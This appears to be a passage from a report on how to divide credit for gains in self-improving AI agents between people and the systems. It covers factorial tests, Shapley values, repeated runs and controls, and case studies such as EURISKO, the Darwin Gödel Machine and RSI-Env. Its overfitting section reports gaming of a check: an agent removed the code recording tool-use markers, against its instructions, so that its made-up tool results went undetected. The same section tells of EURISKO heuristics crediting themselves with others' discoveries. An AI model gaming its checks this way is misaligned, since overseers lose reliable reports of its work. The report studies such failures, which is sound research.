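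An ablation can remove one of the improver's four acts instead of a component. In *AgentAssemble* (2026), an agent that assembles jointed 3D objects rewrites its own instructions, and an automatic rule discards revisions that do not help. When the researchers turned the rule off and kept every revision, the instructions after nine rounds were no better than the originals. The agent proposed all the useful revisions, but its proposals would not have improved the instructions without the selection rule, which people had designed.

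Removing a helper can also mislead by making an agent seem to have absorbed the helper's knowledge when it hasn't. In an example from the appendix of *A Relative-Computability Theory*, an agent answers 40% of questions correctly by itself, and a helper corrects half of its errors, which brings the total to 70%. Later the agent reaches 80% by itself for an unrelated reason, and 90% with the same helper. The helper's contribution has fallen from 30 points to 10, although the agent learned nothing from the helper. An agent's success without a teacher also doesn't show that it never depended on one, since the teacher may have helped when people built the agent or while it was learning.

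### Switching both kinds of change on and off

A *factorial* test measures every combination of the changes, so it fills in the whole table above. The notes add 6 points to the January agent and 14 points to the developers' version. The difference is the *interaction*:

(66 − 52) − (46 − 40) = 8 points.

If the interaction is zero, each change adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, so each can be credited with the amount it adds. A positive interaction means that each change adds more when the other is present, and a negative one usually means that their effects overlap.

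*Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) ran a factorial test on agents that repair small programs for AI chips. Its debugging method beat an alternative by 22.2 points with one language model and by 18.5 with another. The average advantage is 20.4 points, and the interaction, which is the difference between the two advantages, is −3.7 points, so the method helped about equally with both models. Both advantages are multiples of 1/27 and they differ by exactly 1/27, which suggests that a single task accounts for the interaction.

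Interactions are harder to measure precisely than average effects. If the four scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of s, the average effect of either change also has a standard error of s, but the interaction has one of 2s. With 500 tasks, s is about 2.2 points, so an interaction of 8 points would be less than two standard errors from zero. Running all four versions on the same tasks usually makes the estimate more precise, because differences in task difficulty cancel out. Medical researchers have long used factorial designs to test two treatments in one trial. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) notes that including the interaction in the analysis does not change the estimates of the two average effects or their precision.

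Evaluators also have to decide what "with the agent's notes" means. They could copy the notes the agent wrote without the developers' changes into the developers' version, or they could let the agent write new notes there, with the search tool available. Suppose the copied notes give 59 points and the new ones give 66. The copied notes are then worth 7 points in the developers' version, one more than in the version without the changes. The other 7 points of the interaction come from the search tool helping the agent write better notes. Evaluators need a fifth measurement to separate these two parts of the interaction.

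Real experiments that compare human changes with self-made ones often don't test the two together. *SkillsBench* (2026) studied skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent can consult. It found that skills curated by people raised agents' success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. *Skill∞* (2026) then improved self-made skills over many rounds and reached 60.7% on the same benchmark, against 56.4% with human skills and 45.5% with none. Neither paper tested the two kinds of skills together. In the invented example, the corresponding scores would be 40 with neither change, and 52 and 46 with one change each. From these alone, an evaluator might add the two gains and guess that both changes together would give 58.

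### Who owns the eight points?

With all four scores available, the obvious way to divide the 26 points is to install the changes one after the other. The result depends on which comes first:

| Order | Developers' share | System's share |
|---|---|---|
| Developers first | 12 | 14 |
| System first | 20 | 6 |
| Average of the two orders | 16 | 10 |

When evaluators credit the two changes one at a time, the second gets credit for the entire interaction between them. Crediting the system first would make the developers look better, so people on both sides have a reason to argue about the order.

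The last row contains the *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out what a group achieves together. If v(G) is the score when only the changes from group G are present, the share of contributor i is

the average, over all orders, of v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i).

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates the idea with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two together do, so all three have the same Shapley value despite their different sizes.

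Shapley's method is the only one that meets all four of the following conditions. The shares add up to the total. Contributors who always add the same amount get equal shares, and a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing. If the scores from two tests are added together, each contributor's share of the combined score is the sum of its shares on the separate tests. With two contributors, the method gives each what it adds alone plus half of the interaction, here 12 + 4 and 6 + 4.

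Researchers have used the same method to divide AI progress between computing power and better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) in most cases attributed 30% to 55% of the improvement in image classifiers to greater computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared pairs of language models in the same way and found weak evidence that computing power had mattered more than algorithms since 2014. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) used the scores of 793 models to add a share for each company's own know-how. These studies fitted statistical models to existing systems instead of building every missing combination, so the shares depend on how well the statistical models describe systems that nobody trained.

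Even with a score for every combination, there is no uniquely correct way to divide the invented agent's 8 points between the developers' changes and the notes. The points would disappear if either were removed, and no further measurement could favour one over the other. Splitting them equally is a reasonable convention, but it does not follow from the scores.

The shares also depend on how evaluators count contributors. Suppose the 8 points appear only when the search tool, the new prompt and the notes are all present. If the tool and the prompt count as separate contributors, each of the three gets a third of those points. The developers' total then rises from 16 to about 17.3 and the system's falls to 8.7, though no score has changed. *Shapley Sets* (2023) argues that dividing joint effects among individual contributors can misrepresent how a system behaves, and proposes crediting the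 group instead. Under that approach, the invented agent's entry would list 12 points for the developers, 6 for the system and 8 for the combination.

Other measures divide the credit differently. *MedicalHarness* divides the variation in agents' scores among the model, the harness, their interaction and chance, then reports a "harness share" that includes the whole interaction. A model share defined the same way would count the interaction again. Dividing the variation in the four invented scores attributes 69% to the developers, 27% to the notes and 4% to the interaction, while the Shapley shares are 62% and 38%. The results differ because measures of variation square the effects, which gives the larger effect a greater share. The split between the language model and the agent's design also depends on which factors the analyst allows to interact, so *AI scientists produce results without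 reasoning scientifically* (2026) compares eight statistical models of agents' success.

Evaluators also can't always remove one contribution at a time, because the contributions may depend on each other. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses how mathematicians should report help from AI, describes a case in which a person reformulates a problem, an AI uses the reformulation to prove a lemma, and the person uses the lemma to finish the proof. The paper recommends describing who did what and leaving out percentages. That is sensible advice for a proof, which happens once. Where evaluators can test all the combinations, they would do best to publish every score, so that readers can divide the credit by whichever convention they prefer.

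### Repeating the whole process

The factorial test treats the agent's notes as fixed, but the agent might have written quite different ones if it had met the tasks in another order or happened upon a different method in the first week. To find out what the learning process usually achieves, evaluators have to rerun the whole process several times from the same January version. Each run uses a different *random seed*, the number from which a program generates its random choices.

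Suppose five repetitions without the developers' changes end at 41, 43, 46, 49 and 51. The average gain is still 6 points, with a standard error of about 1.8, so the process seems to help. But an evaluator who had seen only one repetition might have reported a gain of 1 point or 11.

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated such experiments three times with web-browsing agents that keep written memories. On one group of 180 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank, a memory method. The largest gap was 10.4 points, but on a group of only 48 tasks, where it amounts to five tasks. Across one whole benchmark, ReasoningBank raised the average by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, which had run roughly from easy to hard, the gain became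 a loss of 4.5 points. The original order had apparently served as a curriculum, which would be an unintended human contribution.

Other processes are more stable. *RRSI* (2026) repeated every one of its main runs, in which an agent's harness evolves automatically, and one of them averaged 43.6 on unfamiliar tasks the first time and 43.7 the second. Two runs are not many, but repeating the whole search is the right design. *RRSI* also distinguishes the uncertainty of the search from the uncertainty of the evaluation. Testing one finished agent a hundred times reduces only the uncertainty of the evaluation. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which ran agents four times on six scientific problems, found that gains from ordinary engineering recurred reliably and gains from new insights varied more. A single run is therefore weaker evidence about gains from new insights, which are the improvements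 people find most interesting.

Such repetitions need an exact copy of the starting point. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* specifies that when researchers compare two improvers, the robots they improve should start with the same behaviour, memory and statistics for scaling their sensor readings. The developers' work is harder to repeat, because several teams would each have to start from the January agent and work until June without seeing one another's ideas. Without those separate teams, a factorial test can measure how much these developers' changes improved the agent, but not how much developers would typically achieve in six months.

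Few researchers repeat even the automated part. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 22% ran the full loop at least twice and tested each outcome outside the loop. An AI assistant did much of the initial coding of the studies and made a fair number of mistakes, but the share was lower, at 14%, in a random sample that people checked.

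### Ruling out other causes

Even a gain that recurs every time may come from extra computation rather than learning, since writing notes takes computing time and reading them makes every prompt longer. The January agent might also do better if it could use the same amount of computation to attempt each task several times and submit the most common answer. If this raised its score from 40 to 44, the contents of the notes could explain only 2 of the 6 points gained by the agent with notes. Evaluators call this a *matched-compute* control. They have to specify what they matched, because two systems can make the same number of proposals but use very different amounts of computation. Of the studies that Chen and colleagues examined, 37% matched budgets.

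A related control replaces the improvement process with plain search at equal cost. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly revise earlier programs, with simpler baselines. One baseline asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. With $20 per problem, it equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. Another, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, did so on six. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the individual results are uncertain, but they give little reason to credit its more elaborate process.

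Human choices about the problem sometimes mattered far more. On one of the nine problems, search had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. On another problem, ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

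Learning can also beat search. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trained a model to propose better rewards for training another model. A random search with the same proposer, but no learning by it, ended 2.7% lower on the same budget for training the other model. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) includes the distinction in its definition of recursive self-improvement, which covers repairs based on an earlier version's results but not the writing of many independent drafts.

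A *fixed-improver* control lets the system change but has the original version make every change. In *SelfSearch* (2026), where agents edit their own code, having the initial agent make every edit lowered the final success rate by 1.7 points with one language model and 2.9 with another. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), such a result indicates that revising the improver helped, but not which of the things the improver had learned made the difference.

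The most basic control is a fresh test, which guards against the winner's curse. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens if a system tries N changes, none of which has any effect, and keeps each one that beats the current best score. If the errors are independent, the expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1),

which is 4.2 for 99 attempts. The score on the development tasks rises by about 2.5 standard errors. With 500 tasks that is roughly 5.5 points, almost as much as the notes appeared to add on their own. Researchers can estimate the false gain in a real loop by running it with shuffled feedback, as 19% of the studies did with this or a similar control.

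New questions are not enough if the same flawed judge marks the answers. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained against its own judge. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%.

### When full reruns cost too much

A laboratory can reasonably object that it cannot train its largest model five times to measure the role of chance. Its developers may also need the computing power for the next model, and the result would be mostly of historical interest by the time the repeated runs finished.

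The objection is strongest for changes to the weights of a large model. Changes to prompts, tools and notes don't alter the weights, so all four versions of the invented agent can use the same trained model. Evaluators then pay only to run the versions and to have the agent write its notes again.

When the gain comes from training, researchers can repeat just the last stage. *MLToolBench* (2026) started three training runs with different seeds from one shared checkpoint. On familiar kinds of task, its method averaged 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.6, and a simpler method averaged 47.9% with a standard deviation of 1.0. The gap of more than 20 points is too large to be explained by chance in the last stage. But the shared checkpoint came from a single training run, so the experiment does not show whether a different checkpoint would have favoured the simpler method.

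Laboratories can also run the full factorial test on small models, but the main risk is that an effect depends on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. These were the move from an older type of network to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. The benefits of both grow with scale, so tests on small models alone would have undervalued them. Running the test at three or four sizes would show whether the developers' share, the system's share and the interaction grow or shrink with size, although extending the trend to the largest model would still be a forecast.

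If none of this is possible, Chen and colleagues recommend restricting the claim to the single run. A company can truthfully report that its model improved by 26 points and that, according to the run's record, the system made certain changes, but it cannot claim that its process reliably produces such gains.

### What a claimant should disclose

Outsiders can check a division of credit only if they know what happened during development. Anyone who claims that a system improved itself should disclose at least five things:

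- a change log, recording who or what proposed, evaluated, selected and applied each change
- the hours people worked, and what they did in them
- the rejected attempts, including failed runs and their cost
- who and what had access to test scores, how often, and whether those scores influenced which version the developers reported
- the code, starting version, prompts, seeds and budget for a rerun

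Software can keep much of the log automatically. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), an agent that edits a harness must record the failure that prompted each edit, its diagnosis, and a prediction of which tasks the edit will fix and which it may break. The next round either confirms the edit or reverses it. The agent cannot alter the test software or swap in a stronger model, so neither change can explain a gain.

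What people did matters more than how many hours they spent. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a system that designs and tests recommendation models around the clock while an engineer occasionally steers it. After an early version had tried eight changes to the training algorithm without success, the engineers redirected it to the design of the network. They also suggested specific ideas and changed the objective, because the old one rewarded the system for predicting the obvious. Each intervention may have taken minutes and none paused the loop, so a count of hours would make the engineers' part look negligible, even though they had redirected the search and changed its goal. The paper also compares how many experiments of each kind the system accepted with the number expected by chance, which is possible only because somebody counted the failures.

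Developers' ratings of autonomy are a weaker substitute. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), core contributors rated how independently AI had worked on each part of building a language model, and no part came out above the fourth of five levels. These ratings are opinions from people with an interest in the answer, and readers can't recompute them the way they can recompute a share from four scores.

Omitting human repairs can change what an experiment appears to show. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) reports 123 rounds in which a coding agent revised a robot's skills and only people could change the harness that evaluated the results. Many revisions passed every test, yet the robot never completed its target task. According to Chen and colleagues, people made about two repairs to the harness for every skill revision that the system accepted. If the report had listed only the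 accepted revisions, the robot would have appeared to be steadily improving on its own.

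## Do agents that rewrite their own code improve by themselves?

Researchers argued over who deserved credit for a self-improving program decades before language models existed. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, presented AM, a program for making mathematical discoveries. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets and lists, and some 250 *heuristics*, rules of thumb for finding new concepts and judging how interesting they are. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. AM applied it to the number of divisors a number has and arrived at the primes, which have only two. AM also reached multiplication and the conjecture that every whole number is a product of primes in only one way.

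Mathematicians already knew these results, and AM's later ideas were mostly dull. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat blamed this on AM's inability to discover new heuristics. Others thought AM's successes also needed explaining. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's general account of AM with his detailed description of its rules and found they didn't match. Some important discoveries seemed to depend on special-purpose rules, so readers could not tell how far the general method would have got without them. The computer scientist Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies into why it succeeded or failed.

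*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) attributes much of AM's power to Lenat's choice of the programming language Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and created new concepts by making small changes to these programs. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a useful concept often produced another useful one. When Lenat tried the same kind of change on heuristics, the results were nearly always useless.

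His next program, EURISKO, could nevertheless modify its heuristics as well as its concepts. In 1981 it entered a tournament of the wargame Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget. EURISKO designed fleets, tested them in simulated battles and revised its design rules based on the results. It won that year and again the next, under changed rules. The journalist Johnson wrote that EURISKO had discovered the principles behind its fleet "with some help from its inventor".

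By Lenat's account, he went through the results after every twelve hours or so of computing, removed heuristics he considered bad and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the win and EURISKO with 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. If that is right, the whole win came from their interaction, and the Shapley method would split the credit equally. The 60/40 split can only be Lenat's impression of how much each contributed. Because EURISKO proposed the changes and Lenat did part of the selecting, EURISKO was an early example of the proposing agent described in the first section.

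### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Small changes to code are more likely to be useful when a language model writes them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own harness. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a realistic AI system, so the researchers replaced the proof with a benchmark test.

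The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round of improvement then works as follows:

1. Software picks a parent from an *archive* of agents, which at first contains only the original.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which creates a child.
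4. Software tests the child on 10 benchmark tasks. If it does well enough, the software gives it more tasks, up to 200 in total on SWE-bench Verified.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have not yet had many children. If α is an agent's score and n is the number of its working children, its chance of being picked is proportional to

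1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.05, so the software still picks it half as often. Picking weaker agents matters because a change can lower the score at first and become useful later. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench include two that scored lower than their parents.

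After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search. The agents gave themselves an editor that could view selected lines and replace single passages. They also added a step that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best one.

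Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, which AM never had. One version keeps the archive but has the original agent make every edit. Another has no archive, so each working child replaces its parent. A third always picks the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
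| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive was clearly essential, and people designed it. Self-modification mattered less. On SWE-bench, the system gained 19 of the 30 points of improvement with the original agent making every edit, and letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11. Those 11 points are uncertain because each score comes from only 200 tasks, which gives the difference a standard error of about 5 points from chance alone, and each version was run only once on SWE-bench. The full system also cost about $22,000 to run, compared with about $10,000 for each of the first two ablations, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation. However, 51% of children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent made every edit, which suggests that the improved agents were better editors.

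People had fixed a great deal before the run started:

- the weights of all the language models
- the outer loop, including the archive and the formula for choosing parents
- the benchmark and the rule for keeping a child
- the budget of 80 rounds
- the instructions for o1.

The instructions to o1 included advice from experience, for example that the agent was already good at choosing among its tools and that o1 should avoid a kind of loop that could make the agent get stuck.

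### Letting the agent edit its improver

A later experiment by some of the same researchers shows how much those instructions mattered. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried the Darwin Gödel Machine on two tasks other than coding: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. With the original instructions, the median test score was 0.0 on both tasks. After people rewrote the instructions to suit each task, the scores were 0.590 and 0.348, respectively. The system could not have made that change itself, because the instructions were outside the code it could edit.

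The new system removes this restriction. A *hyperagent* is a single program that contains a *task agent*, which does the work, and a *meta agent*, which edits the program and can also edit itself. The meta agent starts with little guidance beyond an instruction to modify any part of the code. The hyperagents reached 0.710 on paper review and 0.372 on reward design. These scores are not significantly better than those of the version with hand-written instructions, but nobody had to write instructions for each task.

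The researchers then tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving things in general. They took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This time they froze the meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to produce better graders. They transferred the hyperagents' parts both separately and together.

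| Transferred from the earlier tasks | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is a good design because it separates the effect of a better improver from the effect of a better starting point. Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. In earlier runs, the meta agents had built tools for comparing scores across rounds and a memory for recording which changes had worked, both of which are useful for improving almost anything.

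The gain of 0.630 looks larger than it is, because the initial agent scored 0.0 only for failing to follow the required answer format. Even a mediocre grader that followed the format would have shown a large gain. The transferred skill also seems to have mainly saved time. When the researchers ran the full system on grading for 200 rounds, hyperagents from the earlier tasks reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. A human-built grader scored 0.670.

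In a smaller experiment, the hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. They began with random choice, and in every run they soon replaced it with variants of a standard method that balances choosing high scorers against choosing options that have rarely been tried. The test scores, averaged over paper review and robotics, were 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with the self-edited rule and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. Each figure comes from five runs, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The results provide no evidence that the agents can yet improve on the researchers' rule.

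### Improving without a benchmark score

Hyperagents still receive scores on tasks that people chose. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) removed this guidance in some experiments. Its agent is Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, with a minimal harness. The agent can rewrite the harness, build training data and retrain the model. In the most open setting, it has up to ten three-hour rounds to improve its own capabilities however it chooses. It does not know which benchmarks the researchers will use and has to invent its own tests.

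When the agent submits a new version of itself, separate software checks that the version runs, but not whether it is better, and then installs it. The updated agent carries out the next round.

In the open setting, the agent installed one change to its harness and left the weights alone:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 65.2% | 73.2% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 53.3% | 56.7% |
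| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 82.0% | 77.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 12.4% | 9.0% |

The gain on GPQA Diamond amounts to about 16 of its 198 questions. The gain on AIME amounts to one question out of 30, and the loss on Terminal-Bench to three tasks out of 89, so either could easily be chance. The loss on SimpleQA, about 24 questions out of 500, is harder to attribute to chance. The agent had instructions to avoid making existing abilities worse, but its tests evidently did not detect the loss or did not stop it from submitting the change.

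Other runs had similar results. Qu and colleagues also gave the agent broad goals, such as better reasoning, and repeated each experiment using a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, to improve the agent. Across the twelve runs without benchmark feedback, 18 of the 48 scores rose, 25 fell and 5 stayed the same. Each configuration ran only once, so a claim of improvement based on the best of those scores has the same weakness as one based on a laboratory's best variant.

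Stronger models were not reliably better at improving the agent. In the open setting, GPT-5.6 Sol installed ten harness changes in just over an hour, and the agent's AIME score fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. One run did show steady progress towards its goal, which was to improve the agent's use of knowledge. The original agent edited its harness and raised its SimpleQA score to 85.0%. The edited agent then wrote 48 training examples and retrained the model, which raised the score to 88.0%. Meanwhile, its GPQA Diamond score fell by 12 points.

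### An evaluator that improves with the agent

The agents in RSI-Env lacked a reliable test. A fixed test causes a different problem, because progress stops once the test no longer separates good agents from better ones. Alex Iacob, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, calls the test "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) tried to raise this limit by letting the evaluator change too.

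Their system divides the search into periods called *epochs*. During an epoch, a frozen evaluator, such as an AI code reviewer, grades the agents' work while the system develops rival evaluators. At the end of the epoch, the system compares all the evaluators on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with trusted answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. A rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the anchor. When that happens, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, since scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

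The system ranks evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy to avoid promoting one that was just lucky. After S correct judgements and F wrong ones, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which represents what the results so far suggest about the evaluator's true accuracy. An evaluator that is right in 8 of 10 cases gets 0.53, and one that is right in 75 of 100 gets 0.67. The second ranks higher because there is much more evidence for its accuracy.

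The researchers tested the system on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, using GPT-6 Astra. For comparison, they ran a similar search with a fixed evaluator. In both searches, the task agents used low reasoning effort, and the meta agent that edited them used high reasoning effort. The table shows how many held-out tasks the resulting agents passed at three settings.

| Reasoning effort | Model with a standard harness | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator |
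|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The changing evaluator scored highest at every setting, which is encouraging. But all nine scores are multiples of 1/112, which suggests that each comes from 112 graded attempts. The 7.1-point lead at low effort would then be a difference of eight attempts, which could be chance. The advantage over the standard harness also shrinks from 13 points at low effort to 3 at high effort, so letting the model think for longer achieves much of the same gain as the search.

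Results on writing research papers are harder to interpret, because no test can directly verify whether a paper is good. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of papers from the fixed-evaluator search and 40.5% from the best writer that the new system found. One of the reviewers came from the new system itself, but the improvement remains without it, with rates of 25.7% and 43.7%. However, the four reviewers' acceptance rates for the same writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%, and no human reviewed any of them. The experiment shows that the writer got better at producing papers that AI reviewers accept, but not whether the papers themselves were better.

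In proof writing, the best evolved agent averaged 4.03 points out of 7, against 4.08 for a procedure that people had designed for olympiad problems. These scores came from a panel that excluded the new system's own grader. In a post about the work, Iacob and colleagues call their results early and caution that tying the evaluator to fixed examples limits it to what those examples can measure.

### Who does what in the four systems

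The four acts of an improver make it easier to compare these systems with one another.

| Act | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | RSI-Env, when the agent improves itself | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | o1 suggests a change and the agent writes it | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Evaluate | Benchmark tests | Benchmark tests | The agent, using its own tests | Benchmark tests and AI evaluators |
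| Select | A formula that people wrote | A formula that people wrote | The agent, by deciding what to submit | Rules that people wrote |
| Apply | The agent and software | The agent and software | Software, if the new version runs | The agent and software |

No person chose the individual changes in these runs, so all four systems meet this report's definition of autonomous learning. They were more autonomous in this respect than EURISKO, whose heuristics Lenat looked through twice a day. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a borderline case if "the system" means only the coding agent, because a separate model, o1, diagnosed the agent's failures.

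RSI-Env gives the agent the most control, including over evaluation and selection, and has the most uneven results. Differences in the models, tasks and budgets make a direct comparison unfair, but the pattern fits the survey by Chen and colleagues. They rank the signals that guide self-improvement from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided judgment of its own work at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated improvement gets weaker further down the list.

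Systems that are autonomous during a run may also stop improving if people don't extend the setup. Hyperagents level off within a few hundred rounds, according to Zhang and colleagues, who suggest that the fixed tasks and scores may be the reason. Someone would then have to supply new tasks, a better evaluator or a stronger model. A stronger model helped a great deal in the case of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both the original agent and the best evolved one:

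| | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

This amounts to a small factorial test of the kind the previous section recommends. The newer model was no better than the older one in the original harness, but it scored 9.5 points higher in the evolved harness. The interaction is 10.5 points, and the developers who made the newer model share credit for it with the agent that rewrote the harness.

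### Do these agents just overfit their benchmarks?

A sceptic could argue that these systems only automate the overfitting that human developers do by hand. The systems try dozens of changes on the same tasks and report the best scorer, whose score is probably inflated by luck (the winner's curse). An agent can also try changes much faster than a team of engineers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot show that the concern is justified but does not account for the whole gain. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225. If it solved the same 19 of the 50 tasks both times, it solved about 29% of the other 175. By the same reasoning, the original agent solved about 14% of them. On these estimates, roughly 10 of the 24 points gained in the search did not carry over to the other tasks, but the best agent still solved twice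 as many of them as the original.

Tests on a different benchmark are more demanding. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the original agent, although it had never worked on Polyglot during its evolution. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the original's 20.0%. It also helped other models very little. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 33.3% of the full Polyglot benchmark, against 32.0% for the original harness, a difference of three tasks. This result suggests that most of the improvements were specific to o3-mini, the model that had worked on the Polyglot tasks during the search, although Zhang and colleagues present it as evidence that the improvements carry over between models.

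The task changed more in the robotics test. The hyperagents developed by writing rewards that teach a robot to walk, and the researchers then tested them on writing rewards that make it raise its body as high as possible. A reward for walking does not teach a robot to jump, so the agents could not succeed by reusing an old answer. Nearly all of them wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while agents from the version with hand-written instructions often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

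However, held-out tests cannot detect every kind of false improvement. In a side experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine tried to fix a fault in its language model, which sometimes wrote out a made-up tool result instead of using the tool. The harness recorded special markers whenever the agent used a tool, and the researchers' software checked for those markers in the model's own text, where they meant that the model had made up the result. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers, although its instructions told it not to change them. The model could still make up results, but the software could no longer detect them.

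New tasks would not have revealed that the agent had disabled the test, since an agent without markers gets a perfect score on any task. The researchers found this by reading the code. An automatic rule that picked the highest score would have chosen this agent over another that had partly solved the real problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more common when the functions were visible.

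EURISKO had the same trouble. Lenat noticed that one of its new heuristics had quickly earned almost the highest possible rating. He found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. He eventually put part of EURISKO's code where the program could not modify it. For the same reason, hyperagents are designed so that they cannot modify their evaluator.

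An agent can also misjudge its work without exploiting a flaw in the scoring code. In the Red Queen experiments, the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. A writing agent that learned from such a reviewer could improve its score without writing better papers. The researchers, not the system, noticed this bias and decided to remove it. They collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The system's search then produced a reviewer that accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and still agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time.

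Agents sometimes catch their own mistakes. One hyperagent's changes had made its paper reviewer accept 99% of submissions, with an accuracy of 49%. The hyperagent had written code to detect such lopsided results, and after it corrected the bias, accuracy rose to 63%. It could detect the problem because it had access to scores based on real conference decisions.

An agent can get worse even when it can check its score. In one RSI-Env experiment, the agent knew its target was SimpleQA and could ask for its score on the benchmark as it worked. It finished at 65.6%, more than 16 points below where it started.

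## How much do agents learn from experience when nobody edits them?

An agent that can rewrite its harness or retrain its weights can make itself worse in many ways. A more limited agent can only write notes and small programs for its own later use. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh and colleagues measured how much such agents learn from playing games while their models' weights stay frozen. The first section used this study as an example of autonomous learning but did not discuss whether the agents improved.

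### The chess protocol

Each chess agent goes through 20 rounds. A round includes 16 training games against Stockfish, which the researchers weakened by limiting its search to 20,000 positions per move and setting its skill level between 1 and 8 out of 20. Only the agent's saved files carry over from one game to the next. The agent can read these files and run the programs in them, but it can call the model only 64 times per game.

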